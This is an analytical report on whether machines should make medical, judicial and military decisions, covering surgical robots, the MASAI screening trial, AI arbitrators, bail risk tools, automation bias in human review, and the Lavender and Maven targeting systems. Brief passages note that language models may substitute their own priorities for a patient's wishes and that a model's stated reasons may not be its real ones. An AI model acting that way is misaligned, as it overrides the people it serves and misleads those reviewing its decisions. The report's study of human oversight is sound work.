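Surgeons differ in skill and patients can't all have the best one, so a robot can be worth using even if it doesn't outperform the best surgeon. Hypothetically, if the best surgeon in a region had complications in 1% of operations, a typical surgeon in 3%, and a robot in 2%, the robot would be safer for most patients, though not for the best surgeon's. The relevant comparison for each patient is therefore with the surgeon they would otherwise get. Devgan, who led the trial, believes robots will make every surgeon as good as the best in the field, and is "100% certain" that he will see an autonomous robot outperform the top 1% of cataract surgeons during his career. Ten operations cannot support that degree of confidence.

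If only humans could operate, patients whom no surgeon can reach would go without surgery. Michael Yip, one of the leaders of the San Diego work, says a shortage of surgeons is lengthening waits and reducing access, and that remotely operated and autonomous robots could help. The need is large. Cataracts, for example, affect about 94 million people and cause about a third of the world's blindness, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA research leads to world's first robotic-assisted cataract surgery*.

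Remote surgery, like autonomous surgery, can reach patients who live far from a skilled surgeon. WSVN's *66-year-old man undergoes groundbreaking remote robotic surgery near Orlando* (2026) describes a surgeon removing a patient's prostate from a hospital 35 miles away. The same team had already operated from Florida on a patient in Africa. Remote surgery does not ease the shortage of surgeons, though, because each operation still occupies one. Devgan says robots like his will not solve the shortage either, because he expects a surgeon to supervise every procedure. A robot would ease the shortage only if one surgeon could supervise several operations at once, but two of those patients might start bleeding at the same time.

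Marano and colleagues also stress that robotic surgery still requires anaesthetists, nurses and bedside assistants when one surgeon controls the instruments. A town without a surgeon may well be short of these staff too. Khanna and colleagues add that greater autonomy would require better sensors and hardware, raising the price of systems that poorer countries already cannot afford. The San Diego team hopes its robots, which weigh 60 pounds each, will cost a fraction as much as existing systems.

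The argument that automation would improve access to surgery is therefore good where trained staff and equipment are available but surgeons are scarce or uneven in skill, and weaker where staff and equipment are scarce too. It supports automating the cutting, but gives no reason to let a machine decide whether a patient should have the operation.

### Mammograms and prescriptions

Outside surgery, machines increasingly decide how much human attention a patient receives. The largest test of this is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, whose final results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026. Researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, or screening supported by an AI program. The program scored each woman's mammograms for cancer risk from 1 to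 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

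Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not necessarily a benefit. The researchers therefore designed the trial around cancers that emerged between screenings, which screening had missed or which had grown quickly. The AI group had 12% fewer of these. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that the AI group did no worse.

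A radiologist still read every woman's mammograms and decided whether to call her back for more tests. The program decided who got a second reader, so its job was more like ambulance dispatch than diagnosis. If a woman's cancer scored 9, only one radiologist had the chance to notice it, but skipping second readings like hers helped free radiologists for other work. The trial did not test whether the program could clear the lowest-risk women without a radiologist.

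In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic would eventually renew some routine prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor. The trial covered about 190 common drugs and excluded injections and controlled substances, which include many strong painkillers. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software acted alone, and the software would refer doubtful cases to a doctor.

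When software renews a prescription, a doctor has already decided that the patient should take the drug, and the software decides whether to continue it. Renewals are frequent, and a patient can usually see a doctor if one goes wrong, so people who sort decisions by their features would consider renewals good candidates for automation. The risk is that a renewal assumes nothing important has changed. A drug that was safe last year may be dangerous for a patient whose kidneys have since begun to fail, and the software can take that into account only if the patient or the records reveal it. Doctronic reported that its program's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment is also at risk, so automated renewal should be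 compared with how long renewals take now and how carefully doctors check them. Refusing treatment is a different kind of decision, and some American states forbid insurers to let software make it alone.

### Speaking for patients who cannot

When a patient can't speak, a relative or friend often has to say what the patient would have wanted. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that these proxies get the patient's wishes wrong in about a third of cases. Proxies may feel guilty, disagree with the rest of the family or not know what the patient wanted. Some people have no proxy, and six of the 15 participants in the paper's own study could not name anyone they trusted with the role.

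One study tested whether an AI agent could represent people's wishes about resuscitation. The participants, all aged 40 or over, described their preferences to a program built on a language model. They then said whether they would want resuscitation in each of five situations in which their heart might stop, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with their relatives in disagreement. The agent's choices matched theirs 86.7% of the time.

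That looks better than human proxies, but the comparison favors the agent because the participants had just described their preferences to it, whereas a daughter may have to rely on a conversation from years ago. The study was also small, and all its participants could still speak for themselves. People's wishes can change once they are ill, and a patient who needs an agent to speak for him can't say whether it is right.

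Participants suggested that such an agent could help people work out what they want, teach them about the choices, defend their recorded wishes in a family dispute, or act as a proxy whose decisions need a human's approval. Sim and colleagues favour an advocate that learns a person's values over time and speaks for them in discussions about care. In Singapore, where they ran the study, doctors do not have to follow even a human proxy's instructions about resuscitation. They must consider the patient's best interests, so the final decision would stay with a doctor.

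The argument from dignity has less force here than in a court, because the patient chose the agent and the decision is about his own care. The agent resembles a written statement of his wishes in that respect, but it also has to interpret those wishes and extend them to situations he never mentioned. Dickerson and colleagues found that language models have priorities of their own when they choose between patients, so an agent might fill the gaps with the model's values instead of the patient's. As a safeguard, the agent could give the doctor the patient's own words on the subject along with its recommendation. If the 79-year-old had said only that he hated hospitals, the doctor would then know how little evidence the agent had.

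## Judging legal cases

Unlike a patient offered an operation, the loser of a court case cannot refuse the outcome, even if it means paying, leaving the house or going to prison. Defenders of human decisions therefore argue hardest about courts, and even Huq, who found no general right to a human decision, would leave many trials to people. Machines already settle a very large number of disputes, but mostly small ones that both sides have agreed to submit to them.

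### Disputes that machines already settle

eBay runs the largest system. *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026), a lecture by the head of civil justice in England and Wales, reports that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, each within 24 hours, and resolves 90% of them with no human involved. People are involved in the other six million or so. A typical dispute might be about a parcel that never arrived. Little is at stake, the seller can refund the money, and users accept the system when they join, so almost every feature that matters on the third view favours automation.

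Arbitration is a bigger step, because the two sides agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute and courts will normally enforce the result. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs such proceedings, now offers an "AI arbitrator". Vos dated its launch to December 2025, but the AAA's press release, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), is dated 3 November. At first the service took only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone. The AAA's current web page, *AI Arbitrator*, adds commercial disputes. Vos was unsure whether the value limit was $25,000 or $50,000. Neither the press release nor the web page gives a figure, but the release mentions plans to take "higher value claims" later, which implies that there was a limit.

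A human arbitrator makes the final decision in cases that use the AI arbitrator. The parties upload their arguments and evidence, the program summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. The program then analyses the issues and drafts an award, which the human arbitrator revises and issues. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the association trained the program on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. *Arbitration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Dechert, reports that the association considers the program "not suitable" for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts.

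The association advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. But according to Quinn Emanuel's *What Is the AI Arbitrator?* (2026), the service had not produced any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. In May the National Law Review attributed the same savings to early testing, so the figures probably reflect the association's hopes more than its customers' actual savings.

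The parties see the program's summaries but never its draft award, so the loser cannot find out whether the human arbitrator rewrote the draft or merely signed it. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant made a related complaint, accusing a human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, a federal court in California dismissed the challenge for lack of jurisdiction. The court therefore did not decide whether an arbitrator who does this has delegated his job to the program.

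Chinese courts use AI in criminal sentencing, where far more is at stake than in a dispute over a new roof. Vos describes the Chinese model as keeping a human in the loop, like the AAA's. The main difference is that both sides opt in to the AAA's service, while a criminal defendant does not normally choose how the court arrives at his sentence. Vos also reports that judges in Brazil and Argentina make extensive use of AI to inform their decisions.

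### The last chance to assert a right

Vos uses language models every day, and he thinks courts would lose public trust if they appeared to be protecting lawyers' jobs from the technology. He argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), a lecture he gave in Edinburgh in April, that basic economics will lead machines to inform or direct routine judicial decisions. He expects litigants to agree to this at first because a machine is quicker and cheaper, and their agreement soon to become automatic. He thinks small disputes will probably go to machines, and that calculations such as damages for an injury or the value of a minority shareholder's stake may go early too. A group of French academics from Le Club des Juristes reached a similar view of injury claims, because assessing damages is largely mechanical for a program that can read every recent award.

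But he holds that no court should impose a machine's judgment on people without their fully informed consent. His main reason is that a court's final decision is a person's last chance to assert her rights. A government may use AI to decide how much pension she gets, and she can challenge the result in court. If the court's final decision is wrong too, she cannot challenge it.

This argument does not assume that judges are more accurate than machines, but by itself it shows only that the last decision should be a good one. If a machine made fewer mistakes, a pensioner with one chance left would have more reason to want the machine. Vos therefore needs other reasons for wanting a human. He argues that people have to develop the law as society changes, and that although a machine can decide in seconds, the people affected may need months to understand and accept the decision, and need other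 people to help them do so. He also thinks justice depends as much on people's confidence in the courts as on the outcomes.

Vos himself says that younger people do not share older lawyers' cautious and essentially hostile reaction to machine judgments, and see little point in formal proceedings if they can resolve a dispute cheaply online. If he is right, the argument for human judges based on confidence will weaken as these younger people grow older.

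The last-chance argument also covers fewer decisions than his rule does, because it protects only the final appeal. A country could let machines decide all civil claims at first and give everyone an appeal to a human judge. Vos leaves open whether the law should guarantee such an appeal in every case. One difficulty is that appeal judges usually accept the first court's findings of fact. If a machine wrongly found that a tenant had stopped paying her rent, a judge who reviewed only the law would not notice. To be of much use, the appeal would have to be a full rehearing, which would take up much of the time the machine had saved.

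Consent can also mean very little. Suppose a builder who will be bankrupt in six months can have a machine decide his claim today or wait 18 months for a judge. He will choose the machine, but hardly freely. A landlord could also put consent to machine decisions into a standard lease, as many companies do with arbitration clauses. Vos asks for free and fully informed consent, which would exclude the lease if judges applied the standard strictly. The builder's problem is harder, because only a faster human court would give him a real choice.

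Vos and Huq would both let willing litigants use a machine judge. Vos would also let litigants refuse one, whereas Huq would allow a government to assign unwilling litigants to a well-calibrated machine, at least where the decision involves little moral judgment. Supporters of role-reversibility, who want the people who judge to be liable to judgment themselves, would probably find Vos's rule too weak for criminal trials. They value role-reversibility partly because it supports self-government, and a defendant cannot waive that benefit for everyone else.

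### Whether a machine can be a tribunal

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Vos thinks an AI can probably never be such a tribunal, though he acknowledges that some people disagree. In Edinburgh he called the question "massively difficult".

The article does not mention human beings, so whether a program could satisfy it depends largely on what independence and impartiality are for. If their purpose is to keep out pressure and self-interest, a program has some advantages, because it has no career that a minister could threaten and no friends among the parties. The article also promises a hearing "within a reasonable time", which courts with long delays struggle to provide. However, a program is only as independent as the people who train and update it. A ministry that could quietly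 change the model would have more influence over judgments than it now has through judges. It is also unclear whether a program could give a party a hearing or only process what she submits.

Besides relying on Article 6, Vos argues that the right to a human judge is so entrenched in criminal, civil, family and administrative cases that only legislation could remove it. Australia has no directly equivalent law, but its constitution requires a jury for federal offences tried on indictment, and he finds it hard to imagine a machine counting as a jury.

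He finds it hardest to draw the line between judgments that machines make and judgments that they assist. He sees little harm in a judge using a program for legal research, but the same program can also answer the question in the case, much faster than the judge can check the answer. If a court presented a judge with 1,000 decisions, he expects that pressure of time and money would lead the judge to approve them. His consent rule would then protect nobody, even though a human judge's approval of every judgment would satisfy it.

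### Language models against federal judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a test that 31 American federal judges had already taken. The test, designed by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, was a simulated appeal based on a real war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its four versions paired a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant with a lower court decision that was consistent or inconsistent with precedent. A judge who strictly applied the law would respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's character.

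The human judges were more sensitive to the defendant's character than to precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored his character, as law students had done on the same test. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary written by the language model Claude and lightly edited by Posner and Saran, describes the pair's attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it explicitly to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

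Posner and Saran's later study, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on choice of law, which determines which state's law governs a dispute connected with more than one state. Lawtee, in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, describes the case, in which a driver gives a friend a lift and injures the friend in an accident. Posner and Saran varied the place of the accident, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law took the form of a rule or a standard. A rule might require a judge to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. A standard might require the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute, which gives the judge more discretion.

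GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. According to a passage from the paper quoted on the forum Hacker News, the judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, though this difference could be due to chance. They made errors even under the rule.

A Washington Post column, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, said such results could show either "the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom". In the war crimes study, Posner and Saran favored the second explanation. Norton (2025), an American bankruptcy judge, quotes their argument that the judges' apparent weakness "is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. Posner and Saran's evidence was that GPT-4o decided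 like the students, and that few people think students are better judges than professionals.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Experience may teach judges when to bend the law, but it may also make them too sure of their first impressions. The experiment cannot distinguish these effects because nobody knows which outcome of the appeal was just. It is also not at all obvious that a man accused of war crimes deserves a better result for being likeable.

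The choice-of-law results fit better with the view that judges who depart from the law are making mistakes than with the view that they are showing wisdom. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, states that the human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and occasionally made factual or legal errors. When judges disagree about the same version of a case, some of them are wrong on either view, because if bending the rule was right, the judges who followed it failed the injured friend.

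On the versions that used a standard, GPT-5's perfect score partly measures agreement with the researchers, who had to settle what the standard required before marking any answers. One model's consistency also does not mean that different models would agree with each other. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 decisions in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract when a better offer came along and the other side could be fully compensated. When the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The systems were giving advice rather than judging cases, but the results suggest that where the law leaves room for opinion, a court that used one model for all its cases would be adopting that model's opinion.

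Posner does not expect AI to displace judges, partly because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The same is true of human judges. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites a study of trademark cases in which American federal courts claimed to weigh up to thirteen factors but appeared to use only two. Posner knows this, and thinks models learn only the official account of how judges decide, because they train on published opinions.

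He said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." He wants someone to argue with, which is closer to the argument from responsibility than to a claim about accuracy. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are also no longer the newest models, and a court might well be able to train a later one to take sympathy into account. According to the argument from mercy, though, that leniency would be just another rule.

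### Predicting who will come back to court

Judges also make predictions that researchers can sometimes check. After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what conditions, such as a cash deposit. The judge has to predict whether the defendant will return to court and avoid committing crimes.

In a 2018 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe in detail, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' decisions to jail or release people with the predictions of a machine-learning program. Their main difficulty was the selective labels problem, which arises because nobody learns what a jailed person would have done if released. Estimating this from the behaviour of similar people whom judges released could mislead, because the judge may have noticed something missing from the records, such as a gang tattoo.

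Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this by using the fact that courts assigned cases to judges at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80. Because assignment is random, the two judges see similar defendants. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten that the program rates riskiest, as if it had jailed them. They know how all 90 behaved, so they can compare the remaining 80 with the stricter judge's 80. If fewer of the program's 80 missed court or committed crimes, the program chose better than the stricter judge.

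Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using the program's choices instead of the judges' could cut the crime rate by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. The program could achieve these gains without increasing racial disparities, and could even reduce those disparities. Judges released defendants with a 75% risk at almost the same rate as those with a 48% risk. They tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to be too hard on low-risk people facing serious ones. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than mainly the riskiest defendants.

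These are simulations of what would happen if the program decided. Courts that use such tools almost always let a judge decide with the tool's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of that arrangement in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal record to score their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of cases.

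Randomising the advice let the researchers avoid much of the selective labels problem. Suppose 75 in every 100 people would behave well if released. That number should be about the same with and without the advice, because cases were randomly chosen to come with it. If the judge released 60 of those 75 without the advice and 58 with it, the judge demanded cash unnecessarily from 15 people in the first group and 17 in the second. The difference would still be two if the true number were 70 or 80, so the researchers did not need to know the true number.

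Across 1,891 first arrests, the tool's advice made no significant difference to how often the judge was right. The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75% when the judge had. When they disagreed, the tool was usually harsher. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the tool alone would have required cash from more people who did not need to pay it than the judge did. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, also would have done so when they told it to act as a Dane County judge and gave it the same facts. The data were interim, and both programs are simple or old by current standards.

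The comparison between the judge and the tool depends on a value judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. For violent crime, the results favoured the judge if one unnecessary demand for cash bail was considered at least 0.35 times as bad as one wrongful release. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below these thresholds the results favoured neither, and they did not favour the tool at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

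Kleinberg and colleagues' program outperformed judges and the Dane County tool did not, but these results need not conflict, because the programs, courts and methods were different. Judges differ too. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 judges who could override a tool's recommendations, and found that some of them did better than the tool. The better judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which did little to predict misconduct. The sample is small, but it suggests that the right to override helps when judges use it on information that matters and does harm otherwise. On the second view, whoever decides better should decide, which might mean the tool in one courtroom and the judge in the next.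 Defendants might reasonably object if this depended on which judge they drew.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment tools have had "at most modest effects" on decisions before trial and at sentencing. They cite a review of 22 studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. The tools are only moderately accurate. In studies of six used before trial, the chance that a tool rated a randomly chosen person who went on to offend as riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not was roughly 64% to 73%, where guessing would give 50%. Most tools in use add up points for a few facts, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one based on machine learning, which advises a parole board in Pennsylvania. The modest effects are therefore good evidence about the tools courts have used so far, but much weaker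 evidence about what a current AI system could do.

### Why bail is easier to check than a sentence

In the cases that Kleinberg and colleagues studied, the law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would flee or be arrested again. A judge who releases a defendant who then fails to return to court has predicted wrongly. By Moor's distinction, this part of the decision has a fairly clear standard.

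Other parts of the decision to jail someone before trial remain unclear. Researchers can only estimate what jailed people would have done if released. New arrests are also an imperfect measure of new crimes, since many crimes go unreported and the police make more arrests where they have more officers. And no record shows how high a risk justifies jailing someone who has not yet been convicted.

Fairness involves a similar choice. Suppose that 50 of every 100 people in one group would reoffend, and 20 of every 100 in another. A tool flags 60% of the future offenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. Of every 100 people in the first group, it flags 50, including 20 of the 50 who would not reoffend, or 40%. In the second group it flags 20, including eight of the 80 who would not reoffend, or 10%. People who would not reoffend are therefore four times as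 likely to be flagged if they are in the first group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that, except in very unusual circumstances, no model can be equal in all these respects when the groups reoffend at different rates. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

Sentencing has all these problems and a more basic one. A judge weighs the risk that the offender will reoffend along with what he deserves and whether the sentence will deter others. She may therefore send an elderly fraudster to prison even if she thinks he is very unlikely to reoffend. Researchers cannot work out from the sentence how great she thought the risk was, so they cannot compare her predictions with those of a program that estimates only that risk. They call this the omitted payoff problem.

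In 2003 Virginia introduced a tool to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed its recommendations, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but slightly more would have reoffended. The estimate assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. The legislature mainly wanted to reduce imprisonment, and by that standard following the tool would have been an improvement. Someone who cared more about reoffending could prefer the judges' decisions.

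Stevenson and Doleac also examined where judges departed from the tool. Offenders' age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures, and being Black was associated with longer sentences. Some of the leniency may have been mercy, but the discretion that allowed it also seems to have lengthened Black offenders' sentences.

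## Does human approval keep a decision human?

Virginia's sentencing tool only made recommendations, and a judge decided each case. Most rules about automation rely on the same arrangement, in which a machine proposes, a person approves, and the law treats the result as a human decision. In Baum and Laux's terms, the person is a gate even if she signs everything without reading it. But such a signature does little for anyone who wants a person to catch the machine's errors, or to understand what prison means before imposing it. Whether she would have refused a wrong recommendation matters more than whether she signed.

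### Automation bias

Green (2022) explains in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, leads to two kinds of error. People fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or they follow its advice despite evidence against it. A surgeon makes the first error if she overlooks a dangerous swelling that her program did not flag, and the second if she follows the program's recommendation to operate even though the notes on her desk say the patient has refused.

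Experts are also prone to accepting bad advice from machines, and training reduces this tendency without removing it. When police in London checked matches from a live facial recognition system, they judged them correct three times as often as they were. People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Green finds more broadly that people are bad at telling when to trust a machine, which is what approval requires them to do.

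If a machine is right in 98 cases out of 100, even a careful reviewer will usually find nothing wrong, and each check that finds no error gives her a reason to check the next case less thoroughly. Staying alert becomes harder as the machine gets more accurate.

Time pressure makes matters worse. Suppose the judge in Vos's example has a 40-hour week to review her 1,000 machine-drafted decisions. That gives her two minutes and 24 seconds for each, which is probably less than she needs to read the judgment, let alone the evidence. At an hour each, she would need 25 weeks. Approving a draft adds no work, but if she rejects one, she has to decide the case herself and falls further behind. Official guidance tells judges in England and Wales to check anything an AI tool gives them before using it, but it doesn't give them more time to do so. Vos (2025), in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*,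 thought that checking the AI's advice in every case would be very slow and expensive, and doubted that it would even be possible as machines become cleverer. Whoever sets the judge's caseload therefore largely determines how well she can review the drafts.

### Green's review of 41 policies

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasize that officials can depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies call for.

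An agency can easily avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who signs off on them. Letting people override the algorithm's advice often makes decisions worse. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have often been harsher to Black defendants than to white ones with the same risk score. "Meaningful" human involvement usually requires the reviewer to understand the algorithm, but in experiments explanations have led people to trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

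Green's second complaint is that a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad tool. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that courts have no reason to use the score if it is not allowed to change any sentence. If it is allowed to, the court needed to ask whether the score was good enough, and relying on judicial discretion let the court avoid that question.

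The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The randomised trial in Dane County found that advice made the judge neither better nor worse. Most of the research concerns older tools that predict a single outcome. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that people cannot oversee algorithms. But Green's proposal depends only on the claim that nobody should assume they can, and the evidence for that is good.

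He calls the proposal institutional oversight. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and produce experiments in which the planned reviewers actually improve the results. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in this way. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, Green would ban outright. For the rest, the default depends on two things:

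| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is trustworthy** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only a person |
| **Algorithm is not trustworthy** | Mainly or only a person | Only a person |

Where the table lists "mainly or only a person", the algorithm may contribute if rigorous research shows it helps. Councillors, like judges, can approve things without reading them. But they would consider each system once, instead of each of its decisions, so they could spend days on it instead of minutes.

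### Do a person and a machine do better together?

People often assume that a human and a machine will catch each other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same team used AI agents to repeat the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The figures below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

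| Human with AI, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| the better of the human or the AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Both reviews found that AI helps people, but that people and AI together do worse on average than the better of the two alone. The second row of the 2026 review is based on only 171 results, because most studies didn't measure the AI by itself.

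The average in the 2024 review combines two opposite results. When the human was better than the AI, the pair beat both (+0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One research team got both results by running the same experiment on two tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI, while people who are bad at it don't. Pairs also lost accuracy when choosing among fixed options, as an approver does, and did better when creating something such as a text or an image.

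These results apply most directly to approval, because in over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They imply that a human approver is most useful when the machine is worse than the human, and will tend to reduce accuracy as machines improve. Requiring human approval may still be justified, but for a reason other than accuracy, such as dignity or responsibility. Where the law requires a human decision, the first row of the table is a good reason to let that human use AI.

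The experiments differed greatly, and many took place in laboratories with volunteers who had little at stake, so an average across them is weak evidence about any particular hospital or court.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer can only catch errors that she could recognise without the machine, and using the machine may weaken that ability. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The centres had introduced a program that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without the program in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after.

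Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This fall of six percentage points matters because a higher detection rate lowers the risk of dying of bowel cancer.

Something other than the program may explain the decline. The researchers did not randomise anything, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the patients or the season might have differed between the two periods. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which reports a later trial in Norway, also calls the evidence scarce. Still, one would expect such a decline if people stop searching when a machine searches for them. A hospital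 that counts on its doctors to notice when the program fails should occasionally test them without it.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to choose people to kill in Gaza. Their sources, unnamed intelligence officers, said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point its list included as many as 37,000 people. One source, quoted in Longreads (2024), called the human staff a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the target was a man.

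Meyer (2024) adds in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that, according to the sources, the army knew the system was only 90% accurate. If that was true of the whole list, it wrongly included about 3,700 people, and a check of the target's sex would have spared only the women among them. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Giving each name 20 minutes would have taken about 31 officers ten weeks, and a large army could probably have found that many. So if the sources are right, commanders chose to work at that speed, and the software did not require it.

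The army disputed the account in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database. It denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike. Meyer could not verify the sources' claims, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully do so without access to the army's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

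The army and the officers contradict each other about what Lavender was. They conflict less about the review, because the army described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. An officer can be under orders to examine every target independently and still spend only 20 seconds on each. Finding out whether officers followed the directives would require records of how long each approval took and how many targets they refused, and the army has published none.

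### Targeting in the Iran war

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Its staff used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, ranked the targets and drafted legal justifications for the strikes.

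An article in War on the Rocks calculated that 1,000 strikes a day leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. This is a fair measure of the pace, but not of the time anyone spent on a target, because many people were working at once and had prepared some targets long before. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a fixed military site would normally come from a list that the military had compiled over decades and its lawyers had examined, and reviewers would check it again a day or two before the strike. However, Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, citing a Bloomberg report, says Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours.

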